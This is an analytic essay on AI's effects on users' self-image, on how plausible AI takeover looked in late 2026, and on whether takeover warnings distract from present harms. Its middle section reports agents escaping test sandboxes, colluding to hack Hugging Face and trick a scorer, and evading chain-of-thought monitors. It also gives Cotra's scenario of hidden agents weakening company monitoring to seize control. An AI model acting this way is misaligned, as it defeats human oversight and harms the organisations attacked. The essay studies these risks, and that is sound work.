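When many people use the same assistant, their writing may also become more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found, according to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG*, that Indian authors described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms when they had AI suggestions. But the suggestions may have changed their writing without changing them. An author who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali probably still remembers what the festival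 is like at her parents' house.

Her readers don't have those memories, so the effect on her social identity may be more direct. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore measures distortion by how readers see the writer and her opinions, not by how the text changes. If readers get a false impression of her and treat her accordingly, that could eventually change how she sees herself, as in Floridi's account of how the social self affects the self-conception. None of these writing experiments tests whether this happens.

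In the interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants said that using AI for help in dealing with others had taught them communication skills, given them the confidence to express themselves or brought them peace of mind. Some felt that they had absorbed the skills and become better for it. A few began to doubt themselves and who they were, and one sometimes felt as if their partner was "dating the AI instead of themselves". Interviews can't establish how common either experience is, but these suggest that the same help can improve one person's communication skills and leave another unsure whether a message is their own.

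### Becoming attached

An AI companion that is always available could comfort a lonely person, or take up time she might have spent meeting people. If she talks to it more than to anyone else, it could also gain unusual influence over how she sees herself. Trials so far have mostly measured loneliness, dependence and mood, so they provide only indirect evidence about identity.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment significantly affected participants' loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.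 The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported effects of voice and topic that do not appear in the revised version.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these outcomes, but this may be because lonely people chat more. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by contrast, participants who sent a companion more messages over seven days had larger drops in loneliness. Neither correlation shows that the amount of use caused the difference in outcomes. Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

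Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) detected an effect of AI design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adjusted an AI model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

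In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. When the team compared the versions with 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that level of warmth.

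Overall, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, and everyone's ratings drift a little from week to week, so it doesn't show that AI made 23% of people dependent. The difference between the groups is a better measure. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the figure was one in 11. The pattern is based on people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

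The same trial found that warmth had no discernible effect on mental health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.05 standard deviations to a gain of 0.05, so any average effect over a month was probably very small. People who talked about emotional subjects ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who talked about politics. The researchers suspect that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent in more helpful ways, rather than harming them directly.

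Average effects in trials of leaving social media are similarly small. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 American Facebook and Instagram users and paid some of them to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram.

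A small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot caused a grave decline of two standard deviations in one user in a thousand and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations. A trial with 2,000 participants would include about two of these people and could not detect the change. The trials therefore count against the idea that chatbots are making most users miserable within a month, but they provide little evidence about rare, severe harm.

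Most of these comparisons are also between one kind of chatbot and another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used word games for its control group instead, which better isolates the chatbot's effect. But a trial with 183 participants can reliably detect only average effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times larger than any effect on mental health that Kirk and colleagues found.

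Some users say that AI companions help them understand themselves. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) used a companion to put feelings about identity and ethics into words, and gained a clearer sense of "this is how I identify". *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI as a private place to experiment with provisional selves, away from people who might judge. A teenager might want such a place. But users also shape the chatbot's character to get the validation they want, so its approval is weak evidence that a new self-image is accurate.

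Another participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* had become more confident and more eager for company, but couldn't say whether the confidence came from working through psychological problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". The same doubt applies to most favourable reports of this kind, since people may say they understand themselves better whether a chatbot has helped or flattered them.

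The trial by Kirk and colleagues bears more directly on Floridi's claim about how humans see themselves. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions were 14 points closer to seeing their AI as a friend rather than a tool, and 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation didn't change that belief. But the questions were about machines, and a person's opinion of machines can rise without changing how they see people.

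### Leaving decisions to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied data from ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. Or it might pressure her into ranking the economy above nature when she doesn't really think that way, which distorts her values. Or she might know the facts and her own values but be short of time and let the chatbot write a public comment that doesn't express her view, which distorts only her action.

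Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. An AI model rated this potential in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, on a scale from none to severe. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values was rarer, as was severe potential to distort actions, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

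They also found signs that distortion had actually happened, to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A person who says this can't fit her own action into her account of who she is, which is about as plain a sign of damage to narrative identity as a transcript could contain. They found no confirmed cases of distorted values, but such cases would be the hardest to detect.

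In some conversations, Claude told users who believed they were prophets or divine beings that they were right, and the users built increasingly elaborate pictures of themselves on each confirmation. Among the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, the distortion fairly often concerned the user's self-concept, identity or ability, but more often concerned what other people think or feel.

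The rates could be wrong in either direction. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so, and the rates would miss them. The rating model also makes mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe".

The data also can't show how much Claude contributed to users' distorted beliefs. Most often, users sought out the distortion and built on it, and Claude validated what they already suspected. Some of them might have found the same encouragement in an online forum, or kept their beliefs without any.

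About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations therefore understates the problem for people who talk to a chatbot about their private lives. The rate appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had submitted feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, which fits the experiments on flattery.

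Sharma and colleagues' count largely leaves out the loss of the ability to manage without help. They look at what happened to a user's beliefs, values and actions, and they count losing a skill as disempowerment only if the skill is needed to see the world accurately or to act on one's values. So Floridi's driver who can no longer read a map would not count. The two friends who no longer practise fairness because an app picks the restaurant might count, but only a study that followed them for years could show it.

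### What OpenAI's figures can and can't show

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, which would make these groups about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap.

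These are not numbers of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any population of that size includes people with psychosis and people who are thinking about suicide, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. Let p₁ be the share of users who show such signs in a given week, and p₀ the share of the same people who would have been in that condition without the chatbot. The net harm that the chatbot causes is

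p₁ − p₀.

OpenAI estimates only p₁, so its figure of more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning doesn't establish whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number. The difference between the two shares could be zero, meaning ChatGPT has no net effect, negative if it talks more people out of suicide than into it, or positive and very large.

Even p₁ is uncertain, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms so as not to miss too many real cases. The conditions are so rare that if the system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of healthy users, about five out of every seven people in the 0.07% would be false alarms. The system will also miss anyone who is deluded or desperate but doesn't show it to ChatGPT. The figures do show that very many people in serious trouble talk to a chatbot, so how it replies matters.

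OpenAI also estimates that an update reduced undesirable replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. When clinicians compared the new model with an older one on difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If these estimates are roughly right, developers can improve a chatbot's behaviour quickly, which the case for prioritising effects on the self assumes. However, the estimates cover only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether its users got better.

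### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the findings from the best established to the least.

| Claim | Main evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery makes people surer they are right and less willing to make amends | Cheng and colleagues | Shown causally after one conversation, partly in comparison with a critical chatbot |
| Warm chatbots increase attachment | Kirk and colleagues | Shown causally over four weeks, without a discernible effect on mental health |
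| Biased writing assistants shift opinions | Jakesch and colleagues | Shown causally in a survey after writing |
| Targeted advertisements change self-image | Summers and colleagues | Shown causally when people know about the targeting and the label fits |
| Heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier and more dependent | Fang and colleagues | Correlation only |
| Chatbots cause delusions or lead users to act against their own values | Sharma and colleagues | Signs of it in real conversations, with no comparison group |
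| Smart technologies lastingly change who people take themselves to be | Interviews | Hardly measured |

I put flattery first because the experiments are large, they include people's real conflicts, and their subject is close to self-understanding. Someone who wrongly thinks she behaved well in a quarrel sees herself less accurately, and the work on warning labels suggests that she will find the mistake hard to correct. The evidence on attachment comes from a longer trial, but being sad when a conversation ends isn't in itself a mistake about oneself.

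The case for prioritizing harms to the self depends mostly on damage to people's judgement of other risks. These experiments don't test whether someone flattered about a quarrel with her sister becomes worse at judging anything else. Researchers could find out by assigning people to a flattering or a frank chatbot for several months, then testing how well they weigh evidence on subjects they never discussed with it.

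Lasting change in identity is harder to study. *Significant Other AI* (2025), which proposes AI companions that would support a person's identity, concedes that evidence for this "remains limited". It suggests studies of 8 to 12 weeks that measure, before and after, self-concept clarity, which is how clear and consistent a person's self-image is. Such studies would help, but a clear self-image can be false. A man convinced by a chatbot that he is a prophet may have a very clear self-image. Researchers would also need to ask people who know the participants.

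Twelve weeks is also short compared with a childhood, and a chatbot will change many times before a child who uses it becomes an adult. If nearly all her friends used one too, researchers would struggle to find anyone to compare her with.

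## How speculative takeover scenarios are at the end of 2026

Researchers can't test an AI takeover in a controlled trial, as they can the effects of flattering chatbots, but they can separately study the conditions a takeover would require. AI systems would have to be capable enough, act against their instructions and gain lasting power, and people would have to fail to stop them. When Floridi called concern about superintelligence laughable in 2015, there was little evidence on any of these conditions. By December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on what AI systems can do and whether they follow instructions, but much less on whether they could gain lasting power and whether people would fail to stop them.

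### Floridi's predictions

In 2015, Floridi offered to bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize by July 2018. To win it, a program had to pass the Turing test by answering questions so well that judges couldn't tell it from a person. No program did, so Floridi won the bet.

In 2022, Floridi described the Turing test as a way to check whether AI is getting any closer, and said that no AI had ever passed it, even though the bar was very low. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Floridi had said that passing the test wouldn't prove intelligence, so he can still deny that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, but AI did get closer by the check he proposed.

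Floridi also wrote that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. Developers went ahead anyway. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety document that OpenAI published with two new models in late 2026. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, and rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a first among its released models. Developers evidently know how to build systems with some of the skills a takeover would require. Floridi may still be right that nobody knows how to build a mind, because the ratings concern what a model can do, not whether it understands anything.

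His point that growth curves flatten is correct, but it tells us less than he suggests. On an S-shaped curve, the level at time t is

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is plain exponential growth. The early part of the curve therefore fits many different ceilings, and nobody can tell from it whether AI will level off below or above the abilities needed for takeover. Poultry breeders presumably have some idea how heavy a turkey can get before its legs fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Progress in late 2026 was uneven, with slightly worse results on some biology tests, but OpenAI still called the two new models the most capable it had released for cybersecurity.

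Floridi's remark that climbing a tree is no step towards the moon is harder to test, because only the arrival of superintelligence would refute it. In 2015 he asked how superintelligence would ever evolve from the skill of parking in a tight spot. That was a fair question about parking software, but it has less force against systems that write programs and find security flaws, which are among the abilities that worry people who fear takeover. The hacking ability has been observed, further improvement over the next few years is inferred from the trend, and a system better than people at nearly everything remains a conjecture.

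### What agents did under test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and an internal research model did most of the damage.

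OpenAI let two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many of those may never have seen the messages.

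METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. Within hours they found a way to produce correct answers without doing the hacking that the tasks called for, but they treated these answers as useless because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, speaking at a conference in November, instead described the agents as stealing the answers to their test.

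"Motive" here means the purpose that agents gave in the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and doesn't imply that they felt anything. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, adds in his summary (2026) that the agents tried hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The findings are limited because OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, and because the investigators had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

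Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in 2026 in which its models reached real systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model entered the systems of a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces unauthorised activity by agents back to at least March and reports three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website.

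In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked AI agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark published by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The Italian site TecnoAndroid reports that about 40 agents probed Epoch's real website, and that some wrote to its staff while posing as employees. Trajectory Labs then moved the test to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Nobody had told the agents to break into anything. They obtained no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

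Counts of such cases are hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, recorded 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. By then more people were using agents, and more were probably looking for incidents. Some cases also share a cause. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, which tests models for AI companies, attributes breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one issue.

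### Early sign or faulty set-up?

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the Hugging Face attack had ordinary causes. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured environment, and disabled its standard safeguards. The essay compares such tests to test flights in which engineers push a prototype until something fails. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people want) in released models with reasonable safeguards. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a security manager similarly argues that instructions can't make up for weak infrastructure.

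Much of this is right, and better security might well have prevented the July attack. But it would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. The essay itself describes a small case of the Midas problem, since the developers got the behavior they rewarded, and it was the wrong behavior. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

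The October tests weaken the point about safeguards. Trajectory Labs says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and left the model's built-in protections on, although Epoch hasn't confirmed which model it was. The agents still targeted the real website. Few users would tell an agent never to give up on an impossible task, but people often ask for things without knowing they are impossible.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In those earlier cases, single agents altered a test or looked up its answers. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The change is striking,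 but the 50% figure isn't a measurement, because nobody knows how much more a takeover would require, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones so far.

A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description. Perhaps the system is just trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator helps it do that. This account is simpler but not very reassuring, since gaining control could also help the system complete its task.

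Some evidence suggests that tests make models look worse than they are. In December, OpenAI reported that models that pay more attention to how they are assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, covers this finding and OpenAI's admission that passing safety tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

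Both readings therefore accept the observation that AI systems sometimes act against instructions. It is an inference that stronger systems would do so outside tests, with more at stake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Developers often can't yet say why a model misbehaved. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

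### Does a takeover need intelligence?

Floridi says that agency has "divorced" intelligence, and concludes from this that people can disregard any apocalyptic vision of AI. His conclusion follows only if something must be intelligent or conscious to take power from people, which he assumes without argument.

His own examples count against the assumption. If a program can land an aircraft without understanding anything, it's unclear why a program would need understanding to break into a network, persuade an employee to help it, or copy itself somewhere out of reach. The takeover argument is stated in terms of goals and reasons, but it requires only that a system reliably act in ways that bring about some result, as a chess program does when it wins without wanting to.

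Floridi's best reply is probably that machines succeed only where people have adapted the world to them. To take power, a machine would have to cope with situations nobody had prepared, which might require the flexible intelligence he says it lacks. But he also says that people have wrapped almost everything in devices and data, so a machine that can act only in the adapted world can already reach a lot, such as banks and power grids that run on networked computers. The July agents also found routes that OpenAI hadn't prepared for them.

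The same incident shows what agency without understanding can look like. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get around. The agents could have handed in the answers they already had. Instead, they worked for days on an elaborate and pointless project and attacked Hugging Face along the way. Floridi might take this as proof that they understood nothing, but that would not make the attack any less harmful to Hugging Face. *Breakthrough Journal*, which is sceptical of takeover, agrees that software needn't be self-aware "to do terrible damage".

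So Floridi's thesis, if true, doesn't make takeover implausible. It may even remove a reason for reassurance, because a system that can't grasp why people object to something has no reason of its own to stop. A takeover would presumably need skilful long-term planning. But Floridi himself says that if "thinking" just means doing things better than people, the disagreement is about words, and so is any disagreement about whether to call such planning intelligence.

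### Could agents keep power?

The July agents did damage for a few days, which is very different from gaining power that people can't take back. Some agents passed their work on to successors, so what they created outlasted individual members, but they depended throughout on computers that OpenAI owned and paid for. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Russell says OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, but the loss wasn't permanent.

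Cotra describes how a later group of agents might do better. They would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to do this by about the end of February 2027. The hidden agents would then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents would gain control of the company and the development of its future models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models, which would let the agents seize physical power.

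People can check the forecast for the first step fairly soon, but the later steps are conjecture and depend on choices people haven't made yet, such as whether an army comes to rely on one company's models. Another reader listed possible ways to finish a takeover, including advanced nanotechnology, a robot coup and a biological weapon, and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months. This doesn't contradict Cotra, whose six months apply only to the hidden operation, but it shows how little anyone can say about how a takeover would be completed.

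*Breakthrough Journal* finds the same weakness in a 2025 RAND Corporation study of extinction scenarios. RAND judged that there are too few warheads for nuclear war to kill everyone, but that an AI might do so by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay's objection is that an AI able to commandeer so much industry in secret could also make more warheads. A takeover doesn't require extinction, so this criticism doesn't refute takeover scenarios. But accounts of how AI systems would hold power in the physical world are about as loose.

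### Would people fail to stop them?

The record of 2026 isn't encouraging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. This behaviour had emerged more than two months before agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

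Closer monitoring may not be enough in future. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside them.

People did react, though. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced regular disclosure of such behaviour and came with six reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company later gave outside evaluators access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. In October, Epoch noticed the agents on its website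 while they were still at work.

These failures happened when few people expected agents to behave this way, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from humans. Better security should help keep people from being caught off guard, but more capable agents could be better at hiding. We have seen that companies can miss warning signs for months. It is still conjecture that every company and government would keep missing or ignoring them until it was too late, and the response since July is some evidence against it.

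### Expert estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". The Prospect essay criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Floridi had likewise warned in 2015 against asking people whether something is possible when they have financial reasons to say yes. Hubinger's warning is hard to explain as advertising, especially since he added that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But the essay has a point about expertise, because training AI models teaches people a lot about what the models can do and how they misbehave, but not much about how governments would respond.

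Larger groups of experts disagree widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out before the Hugging Face attack, said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

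These figures have weak foundations because there are no past takeovers from which to estimate a rate. The answers also depend on how researchers word the question. When the AI Impacts survey asked specifically about catastrophe from people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the increase must come from the wording or from differences between the people who received each version.

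No one can yet check whether a forecaster is good at predicting extinction. The tournament's forecasts about AI progress are easier to check, and some were poor. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress, but a forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematical ability could still be right that people would stop it from taking power.

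Small disagreements also multiply. Let c be the probability that AI systems become capable enough, a the probability that they then act against people's wishes on a large scale, l the probability that they could then gain lasting power, and f the probability that people would then fail to stop them. The probability of takeover is

c × a × l × f.

Putting each probability at 80% gives an overall estimate of 41%, while 50% gives about 6% and 20% gives 0.16%. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade someone who started with 50% for each to raise c and a to 90%. Her overall estimate more than triples, to about 20%. But even certainty about both would only raise it to 25%, because the estimate also depends on lasting power and human failure, about which she has learned much less.

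### What is still speculative

Some parts of the takeover scenario are no longer speculative. AI systems can hack into real organisations, they sometimes do so against instructions, and large numbers of them can cooperate in it without anyone's permission. A leading developer can also fail to notice in time. People have now observed all of this, though on a small scale and mostly in tests, so Floridi's comparison with a teapot in orbit no longer fits these parts of the scenario.

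It's still speculative that AI systems will become much better than people at nearly everything, that they could hold power once people were trying to take it back, and that all human responses would fail. Nobody has observed anything close to these, and they are conjectures about systems that don't exist yet, but they now start from behaviour that existing systems show. So to claim that takeover will never happen, Floridi needs to explain what would prevent it, and his point that machines understand nothing doesn't do that.

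## Whether warnings of takeover draw attention from present harms

Even if AI takeover is plausible enough to worry about, warning people of it could make them neglect the harm AI does to them now. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the "dramatic idea" of existential threats takes the focus away from what is really important. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar complaint. For some time, people argued over this claim with hardly any evidence on either side.

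### The four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues assemble the distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. On their reconstruction, critics claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It helps technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
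4. It leads politicians to aim their laws at AI that doesn't exist yet.

Critics argue that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms of today's AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023. The paper discloses this affiliation, which doesn't make the reasoning wrong but is a reason to check how much proof Swoboda and colleagues ask of each side.

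Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people about where AI was heading. More money for AI could also pay for work on its present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but argue that executives in many other industries are too, because they have power and resources. Academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulation by drawing attention to a wider range of dangers. This is true of regulation in general, but an executive could welcome rules for future systems while resisting rules for the chatbot his company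 sells today.

Two cases from 2024 give some reason to doubt that companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted people to talk about danger. However, these are only two cases, and Google's response to an embarrassing product is weak evidence of what its lobbyists tell lawmakers in private.

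Politicians kept dealing with present harms, though they might have done more if nobody had warned of extinction. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California's governor vetoed a bill on the largest AI models but signed several on deepfakes.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some distraction. They show that critics haven't proved their case. But their reconstruction of the argument requires critics to prove more than they need to, because talk of takeover could distract people without having any of the four effects. For example, it could take up an hour that a parliamentary committee would otherwise have spent on chatbots and children.

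### Do companies profit from talk of doom?

A company that warns its product might end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both help sustain this picture of AI. It cites OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which called the potential benefits of human-level AI to society hard to fathom and the potential damage equally hard to imagine. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies use talk of extinction to look safety-minded and so avoid pressure over harms they are causing now.

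Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that exaggerating them would be risky because frightened voters and politicians may demand immediate regulation. Polling from September 2026 gives this some support. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If the warnings were public relations, they don't seem to have worked on the public, though investors may have reacted differently.

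Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off much of that month's alarm, had little to gain financially. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but a company may still benefit from such warnings, because a sincere warning can also raise its value.

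Some critics of takeover warnings also have financial interests in AI. Clegg worked for Meta when he complained about speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who made a similar complaint around the 2023 AI Safety Summit, runs the AI company Cohere. One of the four people who argued in Noema against prioritising extinction risk is a vice president at Google. Companies that already sell AI might prefer a debate about manageable problems to one about whether anyone should build the next model. If a financial interest discredits warnings of takeover, it discredits these complaints as well, so it's better to ask whether the warnings actually draw attention from present harms.

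### How distraction could work

Blake Richards and his co-authors in Noema are among the few critics who explain how talk of extinction would draw attention away from other issues. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that academics have limited time. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can come to focus on the same subject. A threat as dramatic as extinction could start this process and distort research funding, company priorities and regulation.

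They also describe how work on one danger could hinder work on another. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about how their projects might contribute to extinction, they might spend less time asking whether their models reinforce social biases.

Another of their examples is that some users may conclude that an AI system is equivalent to a person or somehow knows everything. Talk of an all-powerful superintelligence could feed such beliefs. Takeover warnings could then directly affect users' self-understanding, even if attention were unlimited. Vallor makes a similar complaint about the word "superhuman". Nobody seems to have tested whether this effect occurs.

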